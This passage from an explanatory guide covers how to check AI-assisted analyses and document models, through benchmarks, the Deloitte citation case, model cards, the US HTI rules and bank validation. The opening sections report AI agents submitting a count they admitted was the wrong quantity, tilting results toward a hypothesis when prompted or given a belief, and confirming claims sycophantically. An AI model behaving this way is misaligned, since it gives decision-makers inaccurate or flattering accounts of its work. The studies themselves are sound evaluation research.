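Performance depended heavily on the type of task. Opus 5.5 averaged 90 on finance tasks but 35 on forecasts. Many failed analyses applied sound methods to the wrong quantity. In one task, agents had to count how many times the company's app had reported couriers' locations. The app reported an idle courier's location every half hour, but the database kept only hourly records. Of 47 completed runs, 46 got all 12 monthly totals wrong. GPT-6 Astra wrote that its count did not show how many reports the app had sent, but still submitted it.

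The agents' forecasts were also overconfident. Across all the models, ranges that should have contained the true value 80% of the time did so only 44.8% of the time. A minister would have been wrong to treat such a range as a realistic best and worst case.

Tomitsuka and colleagues work for TextQL, a company that sells data agents. They ran each task once per setting, and say the benchmark is for comparing agents, not for estimating how well one would do on a real company's data. Scores also vary greatly between tests. In *The Era by Eon Benchmark* (2026), the best of nine models, Claude Opus 4.8, was 76.8% accurate on 33 questions about another simulated company, with a 95% interval of about 62% to 91%. The nine models averaged only 3.7% on the questions that required several linked steps.

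A supplier may quote a much higher score from an older test. The best score on Spider 2.0-Snow, a test of writing database queries, has reached 96.7%, but Tomitsuka and colleagues cite an audit that found errors in 62.8% of the test's published answers. A buyer should therefore ask what the tasks were and who checked the answers, and should try the agent on a few of the organisation's past questions with known answers.

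### When the run, the model or the prompt changes

The same AI system can give different answers to the same request. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) asked six models to analyse twelve years of public appointments in New Brunswick, Canada, over a total of 480 attempts. The models had to identify reappointments, calculate the reappointment rate for each department and test whether that rate was related to the number of appointments. Most attempts found no significant relationship, but attempts with identical settings produced different estimates, some positive and some negative. The differences came mainly from how the code prepared the data, such as how it handled missing department names.

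Cui and Alexander's models wrote code without seeing whether it worked. Newer agents can check their output, but they still sometimes reach different conclusions from the same data. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) ran agents three times on identical simulated data and compared their yes-or-no conclusions. Two runs of the same model disagreed 12% of the time for Opus, 15% for Sol and 20% for Terra.

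Repeated runs of an AI model may agree only because the model tends to choose the same method. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had 150 Claude agents test six hypotheses about ten years of trading in one investment fund. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found that it grew by about 6.1% a year, while agents that counted shares found that it fell by about 4.6%. Of the 150 Claude agents, 60 counted shares, compared with 34 of 35 agents built on OpenAI models. Someone who ran only the OpenAI agents would have seen almost complete agreement and missed the other answer. All 150 Claude agents also used the same broad statistical approach, although 58% of human teams in an earlier study of similar questions had used a different one.

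Gao and Xiao also tested whether AI review would make the answers agree more closely. Written comments from other agents barely changed the spread. When the agents saw five top-rated reports, many switched methods, but often they were just copying the examples. A decision-maker should not treat agreement among agents as confirmation if they have seen one another's work.

The wording of a request can also affect the result. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran 4,946 AI analyses of three datasets, including the football data. A separate AI auditor read the full record of each run and passed 67% of them. The share of analyses supporting a hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, when the instructions were to find support for it at any cost than when they expressed doubt about it. Auditing narrowed the gap but did not close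 it. Merely describing the hypothesis as likely or unlikely had a modest effect.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that giving AI agents a belief could bias their results towards it. They told some agents that immigration strengthens support for the welfare state and others that it weakens it, and told all of them to analyse the same survey data rigorously. The two groups' average results differed in the direction of their assigned beliefs, and the gap was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. A smaller gap remained even after Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any real relationship.

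The design probably explains why beliefs mattered more here than in the work by Bertran and colleagues. Each agent had to try 100 statistical models over ten rounds and then choose one to report. The two groups' results were nearly the same in the first round and moved apart as the search went on. This resembles a client repeatedly asking a consultant for another version of an analysis.

Reading the final report would not have exposed the problem. Across four research questions, 137 of 160 reports passed an AI review for major errors. Human experts checked 40 of them, and at least two of the three reviewers passed 31. Each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so someone could run 20 analyses for about $34 and submit the one whose result suited them best. A decision-maker therefore needs the exact prompts, the number of runs and a log of every result, including the discarded ones.

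The same low cost makes it possible to test a finished report. Miao and colleagues propose an "m-value", which measures how unusual a result is among other acceptable analyses of the same data. To calculate it, they find the share of those analyses with results at least as high as the reported one and the share with results at least as low, then double the smaller share. For the immigration question, AI agents produced 4,392 analyses that passed review, for about $100. Of the results that human teams had reported, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05. If the teams had drawn their methods at random from the same set, 5% would be expected. The difference is a reason to ask how a team chose its method, but it doesn't prove selective reporting, because the agents may have missed good methods that people use.

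Gao and Xiao later used agents to check ten published management studies. One agent listed alternative analysis choices, another rejected invalid ones, and others wrote and reviewed the code. The agents reproduced every paper's main estimate, then tested whether valid alternatives gave a statistically significant result in the same direction. The share of alternatives that did so ranged from 0% to 78% across the papers' main findings. The checks cost between $28 and $96 per paper.

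An expert still has to judge whether the alternative analyses make sense. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026), AI analysts reproduced 579 published findings and flagged 55 as sensitive to an analytical choice that could matter. A medical expert examined five cases from one of the AI systems that looked serious. In two, the proposed change would have mattered but was probably less defensible than the original choice. The other three only slightly qualified the papers' conclusions.

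### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

An AI-assisted report can also contain much simpler errors, such as references to works that do not exist. The consulting firm Deloitte made this error in its final report, dated 4 July 2025, on Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules and software used to penalise jobseekers who do not meet their obligations. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had hired Deloitte for the review in December 2024.

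Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found the errors and alerted the media, according to Fortune (2025). Letters released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) include a journalist's enquiry of 22 August. Deloitte had cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, with page numbers, but she confirmed that neither existed. An article attributed to Carolyn Adams also appeared to be invented. Deloitte had cited a real article by Terry Carney under the wrong title to support a point about software design, but the article was about conditions on welfare payments. Fortune also reported that a quotation attributed to a court judgment was invented.

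Deloitte (2025) explained the cause in a letter to the Department of Finance. Shortly before delivering the report, its staff had used ChatGPT and an in-house AI tool to complete and format citations and to shorten a summary of a court case. They reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. The employment department had agreed to the use of AI to analyse computer code, but said that Deloitte had never told it that AI caused the citation errors. In October, Deloitte apologised and accepted that its staff had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes.

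The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations demanded that Deloitte return the final payment, A$97,587.11, and Deloitte agreed. A corrected report replaced the original on 26 September. On its page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review Final Report* (2025), the department described "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". TechRadar reported in *Deloitte forced to refund Aussie government after admitting it used AI* that more than a dozen false references had been removed, and Deloitte told the department in a letter that it had also corrected the summary of the court case.

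Deloitte maintained that the errors did not affect its findings. That may be true of the code analysis, which did not depend on books about administrative law. But correcting the footnotes does not show that the code analysis was sound, and a legal claim that relied on a nonexistent book needs new support.

The Department of Finance later changed its standard documents for hiring consultants to require agencies to say whether suppliers may use AI. Suppliers allowed to use it must describe their plans, use only approved systems, check the output and keep detailed records. The *Management Advisory Services Panel for the Whole of Australia Government User Guide* (2026) repeats the disclosure rule but warns that banning AI could make work slower and more expensive. Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors* reported plans for a further clause making consultants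 fully responsible for their work whether or not they use AI.

These changes would have made it harder for Deloitte to use AI on the citations without telling the department. They might not have kept the invented books out of the report, because Deloitte already trained its staff to check AI output against the sources. A client can guard against invented references by looking some of them up before accepting the work.

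### A checking procedure in order of cost

The times below are rough estimates for an analysis like the staffing study. A decision-maker can stop at any step, as long as the failures not yet checked for would not be too harmful.

| Step | Rough cost | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Open the cited sources | Minutes per source | Invented works, and real ones that do not support the claim | Errors in the analyst's own data and calculations |
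| 2. Compare the report with the original question and check its arithmetic | A few hours | A changed outcome or period, and totals that disagree | Mistakes behind figures that look consistent |
| 3. Rerun the supplied code | Hours to a day | Invented results, copying errors and missing files | Mistakes in the code or data |
| 4. Have a second analyst recompute the main result | Several days | Missing rows and wrong formulas | Faulty data, and doubtful choices that both analysts make |
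| 5. Try other reasonable choices | Days or weeks for people; perhaps under $100 for AI agents, plus an expert's time | A conclusion that depends on one choice | Faulty data, and choices that nobody thought to try |
| 6. Commission a full independent rerun, starting from the question and the original records | Weeks or months | Errors in how the first team collected and prepared the data | False records, and assumptions that both teams share |

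Step 1 requires no statistics, and a sample is often enough. If ten of a report's 100 references are invented, a random sample of 20 has about a 90% chance of including at least one of them. If only two are invented, the chance falls to about 36%, so someone should open every source behind a claim that the decision depends on. The checker should read the relevant page, because a title search can confirm that an article exists but not that it supports the claim.

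For step 2, the board needs the question as it stood before the work began, so that it can see whether a study of deaths on all wards was narrowed to surgical wards. A clerk can also add up the columns and compare the number of patients in the text with the number in the tables.

Rerunning the code in step 3 shows that the reported numbers came from the supplied data, but it also repeats every mistake in the code, including any data leakage if the analysis involves a predictive model. The second analyst in step 4 should therefore start from the original data and see the first answer only after producing their own.

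An AI agent can do much of the work in steps 3 to 5, but the request should not reveal the hoped-for answer. *SocSci-Repro-Bench* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a test of coding agents on 221 tasks from 54 social science papers. *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that a prompt inviting confirmation lowered the detection rate for irreproducible results from 90% to 60%. It is safer to ask "What does this code produce?" than "Please confirm that this produces 12." Using a model from a different developer also makes the checker less likely to share the first model's tendencies.

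If the hospital's rotas list nurses who were off sick, a second team using the same rotas in step 6 will make the same error, so someone will have to compare a few nights with the payroll. The rerun may also confirm that fewer patients die on better-staffed nights without showing that extra nurses are the reason, since those nights may also have more doctors. To find out whether extra nurses reduce deaths, the hospital would need a randomised trial, for example one that adds nurses ward by ward in random order.

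## Documenting a model for people who did not build it

A second analyst can check a staffing study by redoing it from the hospital's own records. A manager buying an alert for patient deterioration usually can't do the same, because the supplier keeps the code and the training data. The manager therefore has to rely mostly on the developer's documents to learn how the model was built.

### Model cards

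*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers release every model with a one- or two-page record of what it is for and how well it works. Model cards have since become the standard way to document a model. The proposed card has nine parts, and the table shows a bad and a good version of each for the hospital's alert.

| Part | Question it answers | Useless entry | Useful entry |
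|---|---|---|---|
| Model details | Who made it, and which version is this? | "AI-powered early warning solution" | "Version 2.1, October 2025. Unlike 2.0, it uses blood results" |
| Intended use | Who should use it, and for what? | "Supports clinical decision-making" | "Prompts a nurse to examine an adult on a general ward. Not for children, intensive care or choosing treatment" |
| Factors | What could make it work better or worse? | "Performance may vary" | "Age, type of ward, and how often staff take observations. We have tested only the first two" |
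| Metrics | Which error figures did the developer choose, and at what threshold? | "Industry-leading accuracy" | "Sensitivity and positive predictive value per patient, at a score of 60" |
| Evaluation data | Whom did the developer test it on? | "Real-world patients" | "10,000 adults at two district hospitals, January to June 2026, with scores hidden from staff" |
| Training data | What did it learn from? | "Millions of data points" | "70,000 adult stays at one university hospital, 2019 to 2023" |
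| Quantitative analyses | How well did it do, overall and for each group? | "AUC 0.91" | "Caught 93 of 111 deteriorating patients at one hospital and 67 of 89 at the other, with 980 false alerts" |
| Ethical considerations | Whom could it harm, and what reduces the risk? | "We take ethics seriously" | "Nurses may neglect patients who have no alert. Keep the four-hourly rounds" |
| Caveats and recommendations | What does nobody know yet? | "Use with caution" | "Nobody has tested it where staff record observations on paper" |

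Most entries in the third column would fit a rival product's card equally well, so a manager learns nothing about this product from them, even though every entry could be true. A useful entry includes a number, a place or an exclusion that someone could later find to be wrong.

Mitchell and colleagues care most about the quantitative analyses, which they want developers to break down by group and by combinations of groups, with confidence intervals where possible. To show why, they wrote a card for a model that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities. When the model labelled someone as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. It also missed more real smiles among men than among women. A single accuracy figure would have hidden both problems. In the card, they also warned against using the model to detect emotions, because the people who labelled the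 photographs had judged only whether a face appeared to be smiling. They noted that the data did not record race or skin type, so the card could not include results by either.

Their other example was a model that scores online comments for "toxicity", meaning rudeness likely to drive people out of a discussion. Version 1 did badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 did much better. A buyer who had version 1's card and version 5's software would have worried about a problem the developers had largely fixed. It is more dangerous to rely on a good card for an older version when the newer version performs worse.

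The proposal lets the card describe training data in less detail than test data, because the training data may be confidential. Even then, Mitchell and colleagues want basic facts about which groups the training data contain. For example, a supplier who cites trade secrets can still say how many of the patients were over 80.

### Datasheets for datasets

Two short entries on a card can't cover everything that might be wrong with the data. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, proposed a longer questionnaire for whoever creates a dataset, based on the sheets that manufacturers supply with electronic components. It has seven parts:

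- Motivation: who created the dataset, why, and who paid? "For research" is useless. "The hospital keeps these records for billing" warns the reader that the diagnoses may follow the billing rules.
- Composition: what is in it, and who is missing? "100,000 records" could mean almost anything. "100,000 stays by 62,000 adults, with no maternity patients" also warns the developer not to put one patient's stays in both the training data and the test data.
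- Collection process: who or what recorded each value, and when? "From electronic records" leaves out the part that matters, which might be "clerks add diagnosis codes after discharge".
- Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling: what did the developers change, and how did they decide which cases counted? Compare "we cleaned the data" with "we dropped the 4% of stays without a blood test".
- Uses: what is the dataset suitable for, and what is it unsuitable for? "Healthcare AI" gives no limits. "Not for comparing hospitals, which transfer patients to intensive care at different stages" does.
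- Distribution: who else can use it, and on what terms? "Available on request" may mean never, whereas "outside validators can work on it at the hospital under a confidentiality agreement" is an offer someone can take up.
- Maintenance: who corrects errors and issues new versions? "Updated regularly" gives neither a name nor a date.

Answering these questions honestly would have exposed some of the faults described earlier without any statistics. Amsterdam would have had to write, under composition, that Smart Check's training data contained a far higher share of suspicious cases than its caseworkers normally saw. Epic would have had to state, under labelling, that its first sepsis model relied on billing codes to identify who had sepsis, and a doctor on the purchasing committee could have objected to that at once.

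### Duke's one-page label

Both formats suit a reader with time and some technical knowledge. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) reports a concern that cards serve practitioners and regulators better than the people a model affects. Clinicians are also hard to serve, since they have to act on a result in minutes and have little use for details of the model's training.

In *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users with model facts labels*, Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020) designed a single page for clinicians, arranged like the label on a medicine. They worked at Duke University, which had developed its own sepsis model. The heading gives the model's name, hospital, version and dates, so a nurse can check that the label matches the software. Below it are a summary and a section called "mechanism", which covers the outcome, the inputs, the patients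 and the timing of each prediction. For the ward alert, a useful mechanism entry would be "estimates every hour whether an adult on a general ward will die or need intensive care within 24 hours", whereas "identifies patients at risk" would be too vague to be useful.

The next part gives the results of tests, and the two after it contain directions and warnings. A useful direction gives nurses a specific action, such as "Go to the bedside within 15 minutes and take a full set of observations". "Use alongside clinical judgment" is useless because nurses will do that anyway. Duke's warnings were also concrete. Clinicians elsewhere were not to use the model without evaluating it first, and hospitals were to stop using it if staff raised concerns about its usefulness or the underlying data changed substantially.

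Duke could write such specific directions because it both built and used the model. A company that sells to 200 hospitals doesn't know how many nurses each ward has at night or who answers the phone. The supplier should therefore fill in the summary, mechanism and test results, and the hospital should write the directions and warnings, using its own intended-use sentence. To find out whether the label changes what nurses do, researchers have to test it with them.

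### What developers leave out

Most evidence about real cards comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models with the public. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, studied the models there in October 2022. Fewer than half had a card, although the 32,111 that did accounted for about 90% of downloads. Developers mostly wrote about what they had built and seldom about how well it worked:

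| Section of the card | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2% | 9% |

The sections that were present were not always informative. About 85% of the environmental sections contained standard text that model-building software inserted automatically. Only 8% of the sections on uses described a misuse to avoid, and evaluation sections tended to give one overall result instead of results by group.

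Lack of time does not fully explain the gaps. One of the researchers, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each card was roughly 600 words long and took about 40 minutes to write. Weekly downloads of those models then rose moderately compared with those of 92 similar models, so developers may even benefit from writing cards. But 40 minutes is only enough to describe tests that have already been done. A developer who never tested the model on older patients would need data and weeks of work to report how well it performs on them.

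More models have cards now. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, found that 66% of 3.03 million Hugging Face models had one. They counted any card file, even an almost empty one, so quality may not have risen with the number of cards. They also searched cards, discussions and records of changes for references to the EU's AI Act, which requires documentation for some models, and found only about 1,500. Developers who claimed to comply mostly wrote about who was responsible and seldom about how they had met the requirements.

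Audits of the cards' contents find the same imbalance as in 2022. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) graded 100 cards and found that over 90% covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation and 60% mentioned bias, often superficially. These figures are far higher than those of Liang and colleagues, but comparing 100 cards with their 32,000 is a poor way to measure progress. The cards also had no common structure. Information on how to use a model appeared under 97 different headings, which makes it hard for a buyer to compare products.

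*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) examined about 97,500 AI bills of materials, which are machine-readable inventories of a model's components and documentation. The model-card fields were the weakest, with intended use and technical limitations often missing or thin. Data documentation is worse. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues cite a study of 11,682 popular dataset cards in which only 3.5% described where the data came from.

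Developers also tend to write about the model rather than its users. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) collected the risks that developers had listed in 2,672 model cards. Fewer than 2% of these risks concerned people relying on a model too much or losing control of a decision, a category that includes use in sensitive fields such as healthcare. A hospital manager is unlikely to learn from a card what happens when tired nurses get six false alerts for each true one.

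All these figures describe a public website where hobbyists post alongside large companies. They can't be applied directly to the commercial products that hospitals and banks buy, whose documents often go only to customers. But they do show what developers leave out when nobody requires it.

### Public records in the UK

Governments have tried making documentation compulsory. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, first published in 2021, is a template for public bodies to explain their algorithmic tools. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact with the public directly. The first tier is a short, plain-language account of what the tool does, why the organisation uses it and whom to contact. The second gives more detail on who is responsible, how the tool fits into the decision, what people review, which data the tool uses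 and what the risks are.

The organisation that uses the tool completes the record, so the record can include answers that a developer couldn't give. Under human review, for example, the entry "An officer reads every flagged application and sees the reasons for the flag before deciding whether to investigate" would let an applicant or a journalist ask whether that really happens. "A human is in the loop" would be too vague to be useful.

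The standard was voluntary at first and few organisations used it. The government made it mandatory for central departments in February 2024 and later set out which other public bodies it covered. In November 2024 the Guardian reported that no Whitehall department had registered a tool since it became mandatory. Departments published a batch of records the following month, and the Public Accounts Committee counted 33 in total by January 2025, which it considered slow progress. A National Audit Office survey in 2023 had found that 32 of 87 government bodies were already using AI, some for more than one purpose. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the standard leaves out many internal tools and includes algorithms that aren't AI. Still, a member of the public who found no record for a department at that time could not conclude that it had no such tool.

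### The US rule on health records

The United States went further by making documentation a condition of selling a certified product. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. From January 2025, a rule called HTI-1 required certified software that came with a predictive tool to give users access to 31 "source attributes" of that tool.

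The rule defined such tools broadly. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) describes them as technology that supports decisions with models that learn relationships from training or example data. Alabama HIMSS's *Healthcare Reform* explains that alerts, dashboards, patient lists and reminders could all qualify, and that the descriptions had to be complete, current and in plain language. The attributes came in nine groups:

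| Group | Attributes | What the developer had to describe |
|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Who made it, who funded it, and what it produces |
| Purpose | 4 | Intended use, patients, users and role in the decision |
| Out-of-scope use | 2 | Situations to avoid, and known risks and limits |
| Development and inputs | 4 | Who was in the training data, and whether the model uses characteristics such as race |
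| Fairness in development | 2 | How the developer tried to reduce bias |
| External validation | 4 | Where, how and by whom others tested it |
| Performance | 5 | Accuracy and fairness in internal and external data, and any studies of outcomes |
| Ongoing maintenance | 4 | How someone monitors accuracy and fairness, including locally |
| Updates | 2 | How often the developer updates and corrects it |

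This list covers more than most model cards do, especially on external validation and what happens after installation. Developers also had to manage the risks of the tools they supplied. But HTI-1 did not require good results, and a developer with no external validation could comply by indicating that the information was not available. Even that was useful, because readers are more likely to notice an item marked as unavailable than one that was left out.

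In *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), a rule proposed on 29 December 2025, HHS set out to cut back the certification programme. ONC released the final version, HTI-5, on 26 October 2026. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification*, reports that the agency scaled back its original plans considerably but kept the removal of the model cards. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that the rule removes the display of source attributes and the duties to keep them up to date and to manage the tools' risks.

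ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), takes effect 60 days after its publication on 28 October, except for three amendments that start on 1 January 2027. The sixtieth day is a Sunday, and Nonalgorithmic's essay on the rule, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), gives Monday 28 December as the date the two AI requirements end. Hospitals can open the attributes until then. They should save a copy for every tool they use, because developers can remove the screens after that.

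ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that there was a lack of public evidence that the cards had benefited patients. It also considers the safety of algorithms a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare.

The first reason is probably correct, but it may concern the wrong readers. According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of the public comments opposed the removal, and some argued that the cards' real readers were the hospital teams responsible for governance, procurement and safety. A purchasing committee might read a card twice, before buying the tool and after something goes wrong, and a count of nurses' clicks would include neither reading.

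The lack of evidence is a weaker argument than it sounds, because the requirement had been in force for less than a year when HHS proposed to drop it, which left very little time to measure an effect on patients. A card would also help patients indirectly, for instance when a committee rejected a poor tool, and a study of the hospitals that installed the tool would not detect that benefit. Still, defenders of the rule would have a much stronger case if they could name hospitals that had turned down or restricted a tool because of something in its attributes.

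The health department expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion, or about $108 million a year. That figure covers all the changes, including the complete removal of 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, so it is not the cost of the model cards alone. Part of the cards' cost came from building and maintaining screens inside the record software. A rule requiring developers to give every prospective buyer a document with the same 31 answers would have avoided that expense and still served the committees.

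Handing responsibility to other regulators also leaves gaps. The FDA treats a deterioration alert as a medical device, but Nonalgorithmic points out that it does not review many other decision-support tools in health records. The discrimination rule requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their tools use characteristics such as race, sex or age. One of the 31 attributes provided this information, which hospitals will now have to request from each supplier.

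### What a complete card can't show

A model card is written by someone with an interest in the reader's opinion of the model. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged from the start that a card's accuracy depends on its creator's honesty, and that standard formats were unlikely to prevent misleading claims, whether deliberate or not. They recommended combining cards with outside audits and other checks. That combination is still rare. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) found that none of the cards or documentation frameworks it examined included information on audit certification.

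An honest model card can still mislead. Amsterdam's internal tests supported what the city wrote about Smart Check in the Dutch Algorithm Register, but the pilot contradicted it.

Counting completed fields doesn't help with this problem. Mamirov and colleagues built a system in which three language models search for a model's public documentation and vote on whether each topic is covered in detail, merely mentioned or absent. It graded the documentation of 50 models for less than $3, so a buyer could use it to find gaps in a supplier's documents cheaply. But the system would give its top rating to a detailed description of a test that never took place. Developers can also use language models to write cards, so a complete card is weaker evidence of care than it was in 2019.

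Even an accurate and complete card describes patients at other hospitals. Epic's second sepsis model needed very different thresholds at Michigan and Emory, so no document from the company could have specified the right threshold for a third hospital. Cards also go out of date. Mamirov and colleagues observe that developers seldom revise their documentation after major changes to a model. Before reading the rest of a card, a manager should check that its version number matches the one on the screen.

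### Terms to put in a contract

A buyer can turn statements on a card into promises. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase agreements and to require them again with every update. That secures the documents. Further terms are necessary to find out whether they are true and to do something about it if they aren't:

| Term | What the supplier agrees to |
|---|---|
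| Documentation | Answer all 31 items for the exact version on sale, writing "not available" where that is the answer |
| Accuracy | Accept that the buyer can end the contract if an important statement proves false |
| Local test | Run the model silently on the buyer's patients before the buyer accepts it |
| Access to results | Provide every score, with its time and version, in a form that an independent validator can use |
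| Changes | Give 60 days' notice of any change to the model, inputs or threshold, and keep the old version running until the buyer has tested the new one |
| Monitoring | Supply monthly figures, and help to investigate if they get worse |
| Exit | Let the buyer switch the model off without penalty if it falls below the agreed pass marks |

The 60 days and the monthly figures are examples, and a bank or city council could adapt the whole table by replacing patients with borrowers or applicants. The local test is probably the most valuable term, because the hospital has no substitute for it. A supplier may have good reasons to keep its training data secret, and a hospital can accept a brief summary of that data if it has seen the alert work on its own wards.

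The pass marks need careful wording. For the ward alert, the clause might read:

> The supplier will run version 2.1 on the hospital's general wards, with scores hidden from staff, until at least 200 adults have deteriorated. Hospital staff will count the outcomes. The hospital will accept the product only if, at a score of 60, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is at least 70% and there are no more than 1,200 alerts per 10,000 patients.

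Because the clause applies the 70% minimum to the "lower end", an alert tested on 200 patients has to catch at least 153 of them. If the clause required only a measured sensitivity of 70%, an alert that caught 140 would pass, although its true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 63%. A supplier might fairly object that the stricter requirement rejects some adequate products by bad luck, and the two sides could agree to a longer test to reduce that risk.

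Not every buyer can get these terms. A small hospital has little influence over a company the size of Epic, and it may be too late to bargain if the alert comes with software the hospital already uses. Hospitals can do better by negotiating as a group, or by asking during a tender, while suppliers are still competing. If the supplier refuses a term, the hospital lacks that information and should give the model less to do, for example by using it to prompt a visit but not to trigger treatment. With a free model from a public website, there is nobody to sign the contract, and its developers may advise users to carry out further risk assessments themselves. Whoever builds such a model into a hospital's or a department's systems has to produce the documents and run the tests.

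The buyer has to supply some of the record. Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals log the alerts that staff override, the results they reverse and the time each review takes. The essay's example is WISeR, a Medicare pilot in six states that uses AI to screen requests for approval of treatment. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained records of the pilot's first three months through a lawsuit. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians' review of the rest raised the share to 84%. The reviewers therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. The pilot's AI suppliers are paid partly from the savings on denials, so a purchaser would have been unwise to rely on them for that count.

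## Independent validation and audit

A contract can give a hospital the right to see an alert's scores and test results, but someone still has to examine them, and that person's pay should not depend on a favourable finding. Banks have arranged such independent reviews the longest. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, was already issuing guidance on credit-scoring models in 1997, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026). In 2011 it and the Federal Reserve published broader guidance, known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2.

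### How much depends on the model

Under SR 26-2, a bank first works out a model's materiality, which consists of exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's decisions, and a bank can often measure it, for example by the value of the loans involved. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for. The Federal Reserve generally considers a model riskier if it helps the bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks.

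Suppose a bank has a model that estimates whether a small business will default on a loan. The credit committee uses it to approve $4 billion of lending, and the marketing team uses it to decide who gets a brochure. The model's inherent risk, which comes from its complexity, assumptions and data, is the same for both uses, but its materiality is high for lending and low for marketing. If the bank used the model only for brochures, it could list the model, monitor its performance and watch for any new use that would make it material.

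The bank should also consider its models together. If the models for approving mortgages, pricing them and setting aside money for losses all rely on one forecast of house prices, a mistake in the forecast will damage all three. Three separate validators could each accept the forecast as a reasonable assumption without noticing how much depends on it.

SR 26-2 covers only complex methods that use statistical, economic or financial theory. It excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic, so averages like Reinhart and Rogoff's would probably fall outside it. A bank still needs someone to check such spreadsheets, because a formula that stops five rows early can be as costly as a badly designed model.

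### Effective challenge and the three parts of validation

Effective challenge requires expertise, independence and standing in the same person or team. A junior analyst may find a serious fault but be unable to delay a launch. The head of lending could delay it, but may earn a bonus for making more loans. A credit committee can ask for an example of a model that the validators changed or stopped, and for the record of the argument. If the validators have approved every model for five years, the models may have been excellent, but the committee should ask to see what objections were raised.

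Validation has three parts. The first, conceptual soundness, covers the model's design, assumptions, data and early tests. A validator might object that the default model was trained only on data from years without a recession. If a model is too complex to follow step by step, the validator can measure how much each input affects the result or compare the model with a simpler one.

The second part is outcomes analysis, which compares predictions with what happened. Suppose the model predicts that 200 of 10,000 borrowers will default within a year, and 300 do. If the model were right and borrowers defaulted independently, there would rarely be more than about 230 defaults. But borrowers tend to default together in a recession, so the validator has to find out whether the model is wrong or the year was unusual. The bank might then recalibrate the model, rebuild it, or apply an overlay, which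 is a manual adjustment such as raising every estimate by half. Outcomes analysis can't test predictions for rejected applicants, because the bank never learns whether they would have repaid.

Ongoing monitoring, the third part, checks whether the model still works as the bank's products, customers and markets change. A model built on loans to shops may do badly when the bank starts lending to restaurants, even though nobody has changed the software.

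### Vendor models and early use

A bank that buys a model remains responsible for validating it. The Federal Reserve expects the bank to understand the model's design, development data and performance, and to compare its predictions with outcomes. If the vendor adapts the model for the bank, the bank should document and evaluate the changes. The bank can hire outside validators but still has to oversee their work.

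When a vendor withholds its code and data, validators have to rely more on outcomes analysis, which compares the model's predictions with what happened. This is harder for a bank than for a hospital, because a hospital learns within a day whether a patient deteriorated, while a five-year loan can look sound for four years and then default. The bank may therefore need to test the model on old loans before relying on it for new ones.

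Banks generally validate a model before first using it, but SR 26-2 allows exceptions, such as for an urgent business need. In those cases, the bank should tell the people relying on the model what its limits are, and restrict its use or monitor it more closely. For the default model, the committee might allow its use for 90 days on loans of up to $50,000 and name the person who will end the exception. Without an end date, the bank can easily keep using the model indefinitely without validating it.

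### What changed from 2011

Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison, describes these differences:

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks it mainly concerns | $1 billion or more in assets | More than $30 billion in assets |
| Effective challenge depends on | Incentives, competence and influence | Expertise, independence and standing |
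| Independence of validators | Detailed treatment of reporting lines, pay and authority | Rigour matters more than organisational structure |
| Validation methods | Detailed discussion, including checks of code and analysis of overrides | A short account of the three parts |
| Board and senior managers | Detailed duties and an annual policy review | General principles on roles and accountability |

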